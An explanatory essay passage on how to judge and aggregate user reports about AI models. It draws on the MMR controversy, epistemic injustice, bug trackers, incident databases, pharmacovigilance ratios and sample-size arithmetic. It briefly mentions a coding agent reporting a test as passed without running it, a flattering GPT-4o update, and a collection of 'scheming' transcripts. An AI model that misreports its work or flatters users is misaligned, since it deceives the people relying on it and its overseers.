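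Parents are often the first to notice that something is wrong. They can see that a toddler who had a dozen words has stopped using them, and that the vaccination came first. But British children have their first dose soon after their first birthday, and signs of autism often become noticeable in the second year, when some autistic children lose words. Suppose 600,000 children a year have the vaccine, 6,000 of them are autistic, and a quarter of those lose words at some point in their second year for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. By chance alone, nearly 60 families a year would see the loss begin within two weeks of the injection. It would look like cause and effect to each of them, and however closely they watched their child, they could not see what would have happened without the vaccine.

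Parents' memories of the timing were not fully reliable either. In 2002 Nick Andrews and colleagues compared parents whose autistic children had lost skills. Parents whose children were diagnosed after the publicity about MMR were more likely to recall that symptoms had started shortly after the injection than parents of similar children diagnosed before the publicity. Some parents had probably adjusted even something as simple as a date, without meaning to, to fit an explanation they had heard since.

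To find out whether the vaccine was responsible, researchers had to compare large groups of children. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. In 2019 they reported that the rate was 7% lower among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated children, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 2% higher. Even at the top of that range, the vaccine would account for only about one in fifty of the diagnoses among vaccinated children. They also found no cluster of diagnoses after vaccination, and no added risk from the vaccine for children with an autistic sibling.

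Families who refuse a vaccine may differ from others in ways that such a study cannot fully correct for, but a natural experiment in Japan supports the same conclusion. In Yokohama, no children born from 1993 onwards received MMR, yet Hideo Honda and colleagues found in 2005 that autism diagnoses kept rising. Such comparisons can also find real harms. *Our Immunization Social Order*, the introduction to a book by Anna Kirkland, mentions a temporary bleeding disorder that doctors accept as an effect of MMR. It occurs in about one in every 20,000 to 40,000 vaccinated children, too rarely for any family to establish the link from its own experience.

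Many parents were unconvinced. "We know what happened to our children," Karen Seroussi, the mother of an autistic boy, told a hearing in the US Congress. The doctor Michael Fitzpatrick called this outlook dogmatic. Cassam thinks such charges are often unfair, and points to sociologists' interviews with parents who refused vaccines. Many had spent a great deal of time on the decision. Some who turned down MMR accepted the tetanus vaccine because tetanus seemed a more serious threat to their child, which isn't how gullible people behave. They were asking what was best for their own child, as parenting advice encourages. Cassam is persuasive about their character, but knowing one child well does not help anyone estimate a risk of one in several thousand. Parents who said they knew "what happened" had seen the change in their child but not what caused it.

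### Where experience gives authority

Sociologists who admired Wynne's work on the farmers had to explain who should not have a say in technical decisions, if people without qualifications can know things that scientists need. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, complain that their field had found good reasons to include more people but none for setting a limit. They reject the term "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert. They write instead of "experience-based experts", who belong to small specialist groups rather than being spread through the whole population.

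Collins and Evans divide expertise according to what a person can do with it. Someone with contributory expertise can add to the work of a field. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the work intelligently with the people who do it, but can't do it. Collins and Evans took the idea of interactional expertise from their own field, sociology, where researchers who study physicists learn to talk about the physics but hardly ever take part in it. A hill farmer has contributory expertise in keeping sheep, while the AIDS activists had to acquire at least interactional expertise in clinical trials.

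This distinction helps explain how two groups can combine what they know. Only one has to learn to talk to the other, and Collins and Evans put the responsibility on whichever group can do so. For example, an engineer who understands how people work with a coding agent can use a report from someone who knows nothing about how models run. If neither group can talk to the other, Collins and Evans suggest a go-between.

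Experience alone does not make someone an expert. Collins and Evans remark that a person may have "huge experience of lying in bed in the morning" without being an expert at it. Astrology takes years to learn, but an astrologer has nothing to contribute to a technical decision. On this view, scientists also have no more authority outside their specialism than anyone else. So a professor of physics may know little about epidemiology or about a particular child. The child's parent can be the leading expert on that child and still be a beginner in epidemiology.

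It is less clear what a person's experience covers. Collins and Evans admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about which fields are relevant to a question. They also seem to break their own rule by crediting the Cumbrian farmers with long experience of sheep exposed to radioactive waste, which the farmers had no way to detect on their own.

A better test might be whether the experience lets people find out when they are wrong, as the farmers' experience of grazing did. A person with electromagnetic hypersensitivity may have been near phones thousands of times, but they nearly always knew whether the phone was on, so this experience would not have corrected a mistaken belief about the cause.

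### Who chooses the question

Wynne and the policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff replied in the same journal in 2003, in *Seasick on the Third Wave* and *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* respectively. They object that Collins and Evans start too late, when somebody has already decided what the technical question is. If experts decide, other people can take part only by knowing something about the experts' question, which may leave out their own concern. In his subtitle, Wynne attacks "the hegemony of propositionalism", roughly the habit of treating a public issue as a set of factual statements to check. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff asks governments to examine how they define an issue at the outset, who is vulnerable, and who gains or loses.

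The MMR controversy shows what they mean. Officials concentrated on whether the vaccine caused autism, while many parents wanted to know why the National Health Service would not provide three separate vaccines. The Danish figures answer the officials' question, but the parents' question also depends on how many children would miss an injection or catch measles while waiting for one, and on how much choice parents should have. The hypersensitivity researchers came to a similar view of their own subject in 2010, concluding that a narrow focus on how fields might affect the body was unlikely to help patients in the long term.

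Collins and Evans say that people affected by a decision have political rights in it, whatever they know, and only want to keep those rights separate from the authority that comes with expertise. But somebody has to decide which parts of an issue are technical, and that decision can settle much of the argument. The two sides never quite agreed on what they were arguing about, and Wynne (2008) still listed Collins and Evans among critics who had misunderstood his work.

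Wynne and Jasanoff seem right that experts should not choose the questions alone, but their objection does not give anyone special authority over the answers. For example, parents were entitled to press for research on the MMR vaccine, but this did not entitle them to decide what the research found.

### When doubt is unjust

People whose reports are doubted often feel wronged, and sometimes they are. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. The main example in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), a chapter of Fricker's book on the subject, comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury in Alabama sincerely disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man accused of raping a white woman, and convicts him even though his lawyer has shown that he could not have caused her injuries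 because his arm is disabled.

Fricker asks listeners to give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence supports, not to believe everybody. A listener who gives too little through an honest mistake, for instance because a website listed an expert under the wrong department, does the speaker no injustice in Fricker's sense. Even a careless mistake is not an injustice in this sense unless prejudice is behind it.

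By this standard, doubting a report for good statistical reasons is not unjust. If engineers have checked a hundred claims that a company secretly swapped a model for a cheaper one, and ten were true, they are right to give the next claim about a one in ten chance when they know nothing else about it. Roush argues in *Epistemic Justice and the Principle of Total Evidence* that true statistics can still be used unjustly, and that the wrong lies in judging speakers by their identity instead of their reliability. Even if people with a certain accent really were less accurate on some subject, it could still be wrong to dismiss a speaker because of the accent. Roush also argues that considering all the evidence makes listeners fairer. This seems right for user reports, because a transcript is usually much better evidence of a report's accuracy than any fact about the sender.

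Statistical doubt can also be mistaken without being prejudiced. A company that never investigates complaints cannot know that most of them are baseless. The statistics must also concern the specific claim being doubted. The ninety users who were wrong about the secret swap may all have been right that the model gave them bad answers that week. Similarly, a doctor who concluded from the blind studies that patients were inventing their headaches would have misread the results. Rubin and colleagues themselves describe the symptoms as sometimes disabling.

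Fricker's other kind of wrong, hermeneutical injustice, concerns people who lack the shared concepts to make sense of what happens to them or to explain it to others. *Hermeneutical injustice and the problem of authority* (Romdenh-Romluc, 2017) discusses one of Fricker's examples, Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor harassed her until the stress made her ill and she resigned. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, Wood could not explain to an official why she had left, and she was refused unemployment benefit. Fricker counts such harm as an injustice only if the concept is missing because the person's group has had little power to shape shared language. A man with an illness that no doctor can name also suffers from a missing concept, but through bad luck rather than injustice.

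Heavy users often lack the words for a fault too, and say that a model has become "lazy" or "dumber". Most of them resemble the man with the unnamed illness more than they resemble Wood, because software developers have some influence as a group and often nobody has yet worked out what the fault is. Sometimes, however, the company withholds information that would let users describe the fault properly. Users can fairly complain about that secrecy, but it is a different complaint from Wood's.

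Romdenh-Romluc also identifies a problem with the remedy for hermeneutical injustice. It seems to require society to adopt the wronged group's own account of its experience, but sometimes nobody else should accept that account. Romdenh-Romluc's examples include American teenagers who say they are vampires and are bullied for it. People with electromagnetic hypersensitivity raise a similar problem. They have a name for their condition and suffer when doctors reject it, but the name includes a cause that dozens of experiments have failed to find. Researchers now often use the clumsy term "idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields", which lets them recognise the illness while leaving its cause open, since "idiopathic" means "of unknown cause".

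### Separating the observation from the explanation

Anyone who receives a user report can separate the user's description of what the model did from the user's explanation for it. The description deserves belief unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. The explanation is one hypothesis among several, and needs a test that does not depend on the user's experience. If the explanation fails that test, the description is still credible. For example, Codex users had logs of Chinese lottery advertising in their sessions, and those logs are equally good evidence of what appeared there even if the theory of a security breach is wrong.

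Dates and comparisons fall somewhere in between. A claim such as "It started after the update" can rest on a mistaken memory, because a remembered date can shift towards an explanation that is in the news, as it did for parents in Andrews's study. A user who has read that a model got worse on Tuesday may honestly remember the first bad answer as coming on Wednesday. Many AI users can check the date in their saved conversations, a kind of record the parents rarely had.

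Expectation can affect experience as well as memory. People who expect a headache can get a real one. Similarly, a user who expects a model to be worse can notice mistakes they would have overlooked a month earlier, or give up sooner on a task that needed a second attempt. Their frustration is real, even though the model may not have changed.

The hypersensitivity studies also suggest how to make a test fair to the person who reported the problem. Rubin and colleagues recommend that researchers consider including a session in which volunteers know that the field is on. If people feel nothing then, their failure to detect a hidden field means very little. A blind comparison of two versions of a model needs the same check, so the user should first point out the difference while the versions are labelled. The user should also help choose the tasks, because they know where the trouble appeared.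 Both sides should agree beforehand on what result would count against the explanation, since afterwards a disappointed user can easily blame the tasks, as can a company if the user turns out to be right.

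## Collecting user reports and counting them

Users sometimes start testing an explanation before the company does. In September 2020 the researcher Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter's software automatically cropped large pictures, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. Other users posted their own pictures to see whose face the software would keep, and compared the results. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

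*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gave this kind of activity its name. An audit here means repeatedly testing a system to find out how it behaves. The paper compares four cases, including one in which small businesses investigated whether the review site Yelp hid good reviews of firms that did not buy advertising. An everyday audit can go through four stages: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people propose explanations and test them, and the company fixes something, though many audits stop before the last stage. Professional auditors miss some of these problems because they do not know where to look. One team spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that described pictures, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

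The four cases were already well known, so they cannot show how often users in such efforts are right. In an analysis published in May 2021, Twitter compared many pairs of portraits and found that its cropping software departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people, so the users who suspected racial bias were right about its direction. Others had complained that the software cropped women out of a group photograph. It had done so, but overall it favoured women over men by 8%.

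### Feedback buttons and bug trackers

The easiest way to report a bad answer is to press the thumbs-down button beneath it. This can give the developer the conversation, the model version and the settings, and the developer also knows how many answers went unrated. But a click without a comment doesn't show whether the answer was false, rude or merely unwelcome. People also rate answers on what they can judge immediately. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI says that a new training signal based on these ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

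Feedback buttons also miss people who have left. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 heavy users and a tenth of them report it each month. If 400 switch to another product, reports fall from 100 to 60 even though the fault hasn't been fixed. Others stay but don't report it because a report may send the developer the whole conversation, which can include an employer's code or a patient's history. People who use a model for sensitive work may therefore be less likely than other users to report its failures.

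Software developers report problems on public bug trackers, usually in more detail than a click can give. Anyone can read the reports and add to them, but many are unusable. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) examined the trackers for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which together held 26,675 issues of all kinds. Of these, 6,051 were closed and labelled "bug". They read these reports and removed duplicates, reports about abandoned features, developers' own test entries and cases where the user had made a mistake. This left 3,864 of the reports (64%), and 53% of those about Gemini CLI.

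The researchers did not count a wrong answer from the model as a bug unless it happened consistently, because some inaccuracy is normal for a language model. This is reasonable in a study of software faults, but it means that a complaint such as "the model has become careless" can be excluded from the statistics by definition, even if it is true. The study also included only complaints that had been closed.

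In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects from January 2024 to September 2026, and found that the share involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These reports tended to be more complete than others, but were not necessarily more likely to be right. They can be a heavy burden on the people who maintain the software. The curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026, when fewer than 5% described real vulnerabilities. By April the share had recovered to about 16%, and by October curl's maintainer was describing the problem as "high volume, high quality".

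### Forums and social media

People who would never file a bug report still post on forums, and outsiders can study the posts without a company's permission. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected discussions of seven chatbots from 51 sections of Reddit, from November 2022 to June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the complaints into seven categories taken from a US government framework for managing AI risk. It matched the researchers' labels in 87% of a sample of 200. On average across the chatbots, 61.3% of the complaints concerned whether the product worked correctly and reliably. Of all complaints, 4.52% concerned fairness and 3.85% concerned privacy.

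These figures are shares of complaints, so they do not show that privacy failures are rare. Users can often see that an answer is wrong, but they seldom learn that the model gave someone else a better one, or what the company did with their conversation. Li and colleagues also began with top-ranking posts, which favours posts that other readers liked. They found that complaints differed by product. Claude's users, for example, complained more than expected about service disruptions, and ChatGPT's about safety, including psychological harm. These patterns could reflect differences in the products, in who uses them, or in what they use them for.

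*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) followed a single forum for longer, analysing 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. Reddit's users are younger than the general population and more often male, white and educated, and they write about what seems worth posting. Posts about programming became less common, for instance, probably because using ChatGPT for it had become routine or because programmers had moved to specialist forums.

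Complaints about a model can differ greatly from its most common uses. In 1,332 posts from the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of those posts (30.5%) involved therapy, companionship or a sense of emotional loss. An earlier study had found that such uses made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of complaints and the second is a share of messages. A person who confides in ChatGPT may send few messages but be far more upset by a change than someone who uses it for spreadsheets, and upset people are more likely to post. Neither figure measures how many users the change hurt or how badly.

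Public posts can still give an early warning. Dai and her co-authors built a monitor called PuLSE, which tracks the share of posts on each topic and raises an alert when that share grows by more than a set factor. Daily checks would normally produce a false alarm eventually, so PuLSE uses a statistical test that keeps the total risk of one below a chosen limit however long it runs. On the old posts, it detected the growth in emotional use of ChatGPT by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. But the researchers already knew what had happened next, which makes it easier to choose the right topics to watch.

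### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system harmed or could have harmed someone. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD rely heavily on news stories, so the reports usually come from journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that relying on news gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely makes the news, unlike sudden, alarming events, and that none of the records contains a child's own account.

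Most of what heavy users notice, such as a coding agent reporting a test as passed without running it, will never appear in such a database because it is not news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects transcripts that users have posted on X, adds that entries can take weeks or months to appear. Even a published case may be hard to classify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable.

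The number of entries is also a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the count depends on how likely the systems are to cause harm each time someone uses them, how much people use them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm, the count can quadruple while the systems stay just as safe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that individual incidents instead attract less coverage as AI becomes ordinary, and that this probably outweighs the extra attention. Companies' own figures have a similar problem, since a company that spends more on looking for misuse will find more of it.

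Entries also differ greatly in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individuals, so nearly all of the estimated cases must come from a few entries that each cover many people or conversations. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases rose at least five thousandfold, but neither figure is a good estimate of how much the harm itself grew.

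### Helping users to investigate

Researchers have tried giving ordinary users better tools instead of waiting for complaints. In 2022 Michelle Lam and colleagues had 17 people with no technical training use one such tool, IndieLabel, to audit a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person labelled a few comments, and the tool used other people's labels to predict how that person would judge thousands more. It then showed the subjects on which the person and the model would probably disagree. The participants found problems that experts had already documented and raised others that had received less attention, such as the model flagging slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed.

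*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to image generators. In the study, 45 university students used the WeAudit tool to audit Stable Diffusion. The tool can show the results of two requests side by side. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Of the students' 164 reports, 74% involved a comparison like this. On the report form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like without the problem. The last answer is useful even if nobody adopts the suggestion, because it often makes the user's objection clearer.

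Ten people who evaluate AI systems for a living found the reports useful, but the coverage was uneven. Of the tags naming an affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, which were also common subjects in the examples and in public discussion. Students who looked at more of the tool's examples reported more problems per request, but often submitted small variations on those examples. An organisation that shows people what to look for will probably get more reports of that kind, and the increase is not evidence that the problem is growing.

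Majority voting is also a poor way to decide whether a reported harm is real when few of the voters would experience it, though it is a reasonable way to find badly written reports. Deng and colleagues asked 84 people recruited online whether they could understand why each reporter considered the pictures harmful. On average, about 80% could. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that the reporters in these cases belonged to minorities with few members among the checkers.

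AI can do part of the work, with mixed results. When Park and colleagues gave their 71 auditors AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports, the average success rate against the shopping assistant rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Some of that increase may come from how the auditors judged the answers, because they decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, and the AI detector flagged a failure in 89% of exchanges. With AI help, they rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% without it.

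The median report was 52 words long instead of 16, but the auditors submitted 150 of the 160 AI drafts unchanged. One said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". If thousands of users reported faults this way, a developer might mostly be counting the opinions of the model that wrote the drafts. A report should therefore make clear which parts came from the user and which from an AI.

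### What a usable report contains

Software engineers know fairly well what they need from a bug report. Liu and colleagues looked for seven elements: a summary, the affected component, the conditions that trigger the fault, steps to reproduce it, what happened, what should have happened, and the user's computer setup. Reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the fault had about twice the odds of being valid, but AI help with the writing made no such difference. Maintainers still rejected 24% of AI-generated reproductions, compared with 5% of the others, so users should run an AI-generated reproduction before sending it.

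A report about a language model also has to deal with randomness and with settings that the user may not be able to see. A heavy user can make one useful by including:

- **Version:** the exact names and version numbers of the model and the harness, and whether the product chooses the model automatically.
- **Date:** the day and time of the failure, with the time zone and any request identifier, so that engineers can find it in their logs.
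- **Settings:** reasoning effort, memory, custom instructions and connected tools.
- **Full transcript:** everything from the first message on, including the files the model read and the commands it ran.
- **Expected behaviour:** what the model should have done, with an earlier good result on the same task if there is one.
- **Number of attempts:** how many times the user tried the same request in a fresh session and how often it failed, such as three times out of ten.
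- **Failures to reproduce:** any versions, computers or wordings with which the fault did not appear.

People tend to leave out the last two because they seem to weaken the complaint. But "it failed three times out of ten" lets an engineer estimate how many runs a test will need. Ruling out a fault can take many clean runs. If a model fails in one attempt out of 20, ten attempts will all succeed 60% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An engineer who closes a report as "cannot reproduce" after two tries has therefore learned very little.

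A full transcript may contain passwords, clients' names or private confessions, and on a public tracker everyone can read it. The user can remove these details and mark where they were, but sometimes the missing text is what triggered the fault. Reproducing the problem in a new session with invented data is safer, but this often fails for faults that appear only after hours of work. The user may then have to choose between privacy and a convincing report, or send the transcript to the developer privately.

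Security researchers have an established procedure for reporting weaknesses. They tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. Some companies pay for such reports. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed something similar for AI flaws. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as including a standard worksheet for reporting a flaw, a sample procedure for handling the report and a review of the legal and policy questions. A common form would save users from guessing what each company wants and make reports about different products easier to compare.

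Dai and colleagues approve of the proposal but think it is not enough, because such programmes usually deal with one flaw at a time. That works for a fault that one good example can prove, such as a command that deletes the wrong file, but less well for a claim that a model forgets instructions more often than it used to, since every model forgets some instructions.

### Adding the reports together

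Dai and colleagues proposed a system called aggregated individual reporting in 2025 and revised the proposal in June 2026. Under their proposal, people who use or are affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it, and an organisation combines the reports over time to describe how the AI system behaves. Certain results lead to action, such as withdrawing a version or starting an investigation. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

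Social media already collects and counts some user reports by accident. When the flattering version of GPT-4o appeared, users of X posted examples, and likes and reposts served as a rough count of how many people agreed. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Journalists wrote about them, but the company took no comparably quick and public action. Dai and colleagues give the obvious reason that the delusions were a harder problem, which the company could not fix by restoring an old version. They also suggest that flattery was likely to go viral because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affects a few people badly and cannot be shown in one screenshot may never get as much attention.

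Collecting complaints does not by itself lead anyone to look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond, so many people get an answer. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics who did so found worrying trends.

The developer is the obvious organisation to run a reporting system because it knows when it changed the model, can look up the sessions and can fix the fault. It can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A large customer is sometimes better placed. One hospital system collected its clinicians' comments on software that writes up medical appointments, and could press the supplier for changes and tell its staff what to watch for. An independent group can publish findings that a company would rather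 hide, but it lacks the company's data and often has no steady funding. In 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used reports from volunteers to show that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

Whoever runs a reporting system has to decide who may report, what they must include and what pattern of reports will lead to action. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists similar decisions for a system run by a government, and adds who must report and who receives the results. The law determines whether a company must then respond. The operator's choices affect which reports arrive. Paying for confirmed faults brings in more reports, including some from people trying to cheat. Showing users what others have reported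 can help them recognise a problem or lead them to describe their own experience in someone else's words.

Aviation still has trouble with voluntary reporting after decades of experience. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a study of US airlines found that voluntary reports tend to increase after accidents, and interviews with pilots in Greece found that fear of blame keeps some of them from reporting. A rise in reports can therefore mean that people have become more alert or less afraid. AI users have less to fear than pilots, but a programmer who let an agent delete a client's data may not want to describe it on a public tracker under their own name.

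### How drug safety turns reports into a signal

Medicine regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects, and have methods for handling it. In the United States, two government health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can report an illness that followed a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. The agencies look for a signal, which is a pattern across many reports that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause.

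In early 2021 doctors in several places noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had recently had a Covid-19 vaccine. Each had seen only a few cases. Matthew Oster and colleagues then reviewed the reports to VAERS up to August 2021 and published the results in *JAMA* in 2022. Of the 1,991 reports of myocarditis after the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, 1,626 met a standard definition. They divided the cases in each age group and sex by the number of doses given to that group, and compared these rates with how often myocarditis normally occurs. The rate was highest in boys of 16 and 17 after the second Pfizer dose, at about 106 cases per million doses, many times the usual rate. An average over everyone vaccinated would have hidden most of this increase. Dai and colleagues argue that routinely breaking reports down by group would have identified the people at risk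 sooner.

The investigators could calculate a rate because they knew the number of doses. Regulators often have no good figure for how many people took a drug, but they can compare its reports with those for other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular problem, divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues suggested investigating when the ratio is at least 2, is based on at least three cases, and is unlikely to be due to chance.

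The same calculation works for versions of a model. Suppose that a developer, or a group of users, has collected 1,400 reports, and that 200 of them concern one version:

| | Reports that mention forgetting | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version in question | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| All other versions | 60 | 1,200 | 5% |

The ratio is 20% divided by 5%, which is 4. If each report came from a different person who decided independently to write, the uncertainty from chance alone would put the ratio between about 2.8 and 5.8, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. This is a strong signal by drug-safety standards, and somebody should read those 40 reports.

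The ratio of 4 compares shares of complaints. It does not mean that the version forgets instructions four times as often, or that it forgets in 20% of conversations. The 200 in the table counts complaints, and most conversations never lead to one. Suppose people had two million conversations with this version and one million with all the others. That makes 20 reports of forgetting per million conversations for this version and 60 for the rest. Users reported forgetting a third as often with this version, but the ratio is still 4. This can happen if the version fixed most of the other problems people used to complain about, so that forgetting makes up more of the complaints that remain.

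Publicity can create a signal too. If 30 of the 40 people wrote in only because they had seen a popular post about the version's bad memory, without the post there would have been 10 such reports out of 170, and the ratio would have been 1.2. Duplicate reports have a similar effect. Many unrelated complaints can hide a real problem. If the company raised its prices along with the new version and received 600 extra reports about that, the 40 would be 5% of 800, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though the model's memory was just as bad.

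The people using each version may also differ. People who choose a new version for long programming sessions give it more chances to forget something than people who ask an older one for recipes. Comparing only reports about sessions of similar length would remove some of that difference, which is another reason to ask for full transcripts.

To estimate the failure rate, someone has to look at conversations that nobody complained about. Mengesha and colleagues recommend first writing the question down, specifying who or what is at risk, in which situation, which event counts and over what period. In the invented example, the question could be how many of one week's conversations of more than 50 messages included an instruction that the model later ignored. The developer could then pick 500 of these long conversations at random from each version and have people check them without knowing which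 version they were reading. If the model had ignored an instruction in 45 conversations with the new version and 15 with the old one, the rates would be 9% and 3%. The 40 users would have been right that something was wrong, and the developer would know how often it happened.

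## Testing a claim that a model has got worse

A user who says that a model has got worse is comparing what it does now with what it did weeks or months ago. The model may have changed since then, but so may the software around it, the user's work or the user. To find out which change caused the apparent decline, someone has to reverse them one at a time and see whether the old quality comes back.

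### Eight explanations

| Explanation | What to try | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Repeat old tasks with the old harness and settings, on several days | Results are worse and stay worse |
| Changed harness or settings | Go back to the old harness release and settings with the same model | The old quality returns |
| Serving fault | Send the same requests at other times, or through another company that hosts the model | Bad results cluster in certain hours or at one company |
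| Harder tasks | Repeat one of last month's tasks in today's copy of the project | The model does it as well as before |
| Larger codebase | Repeat that task in today's copy and in a copy saved last month | The model does well only in the old copy |
| Longer sessions | Repeat a failed request in a fresh session | The request succeeds |
| Rising expectations | Mix saved old answers with new ones, hide the dates and rate them all | The old answers get lower marks than the user gave them at the time |
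| Chance | Change nothing and keep recording results | The average returns to its earlier level |

All eight can feel the same to the user, but any two of them predict different results for at least one of these tests. Some pairs are easy to confuse. Harder tasks and rising expectations often occur together, because people give a model more ambitious work once it has done well. A large codebase can look like a problem with long sessions, since reading a large project fills up a session sooner. Serving faults and bad luck both end without the user doing anything, but a serving fault affects many users in the same hours, while bad luck affects different users on different days.

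Users can often reinstall an old harness, but they can't restore an old system prompt that the company keeps on its own servers. They can avoid that prompt by calling the model through its API, the connection that other programs use. If the model does well there and badly in the product, the problem is probably in the software around it. Even with full access, Anthropic needed more than a week in spring 2026 to confirm the cause of one harness bug, partly because two unrelated experiments had made the bug hard to reproduce.

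Users often suspect that a company has secretly changed a model's weights. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that Anthropic has said it does not change the weights without changing the version number. He also reports that a faulty upgrade to the serving software made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours, so a model can get worse while its weights stay the same.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change directly, because some APIs return the model's probabilities for the next piece of text as well as the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a program that asked 189 such services for a single piece of text every hour for more than four months, and compared each day's probabilities with those of the day before. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. Two companies replied that they could not share details, and one of them,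 Nebius AI, added that it made changes regularly.

This method can show that something changed, but not what caused the change or whether the model got better or worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, a new system prompt and quantization among the possible causes. Quantization means storing the weights less precisely to save memory and computing power.

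### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a coding agent completes 58% of a large set of programming tasks. Its score on a random 50 of them will vary by chance. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks, so halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. At 58%, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way for 50 tasks and about 2.6 for 1,400.

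Comparing two versions takes more tasks still, because luck affects both scores. Suppose the true rate falls from 58% to 55%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of tasks needed for each version is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,300

A person who gives an agent ten tasks a day would need 14 months with each version to detect a three-point fall. No user can reliably notice a fall that small from experience, however many hours they work. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 58% to 38% takes about 94 tasks per version, which is less than two weeks' work for that person.

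A fault can be that large for some users and still hardly change the average. If it lowers the pass rate by 20 points but affects only 16% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 × 20, or 3.2 points. A tester who samples from all requests needs about 3,800 tasks per version to have the same chance of detecting the fault as a tester who can pick out the affected requests and run 94. If a service keeps sending the same people to the faulty servers, about one user in six has an agent that fails most of the time, while the company sees only a small drop in the overall pass rate.

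Short faults are also hard to see in an average. A fault of 56.5 hours takes up less than 8% of a 30-day month. Even if it lowered the score on every request in that time by 20 points, the month's average would fall by only 1.6 points. Engineers who know the day and hour of the bad answers can examine that period by itself.

### The Marginlab tracker

Marginlab, a group independent of the AI companies, runs a public daily test of Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the best current model. The test therefore covers what customers get, but a fall in the score could come from a change in either the model or Claude Code.

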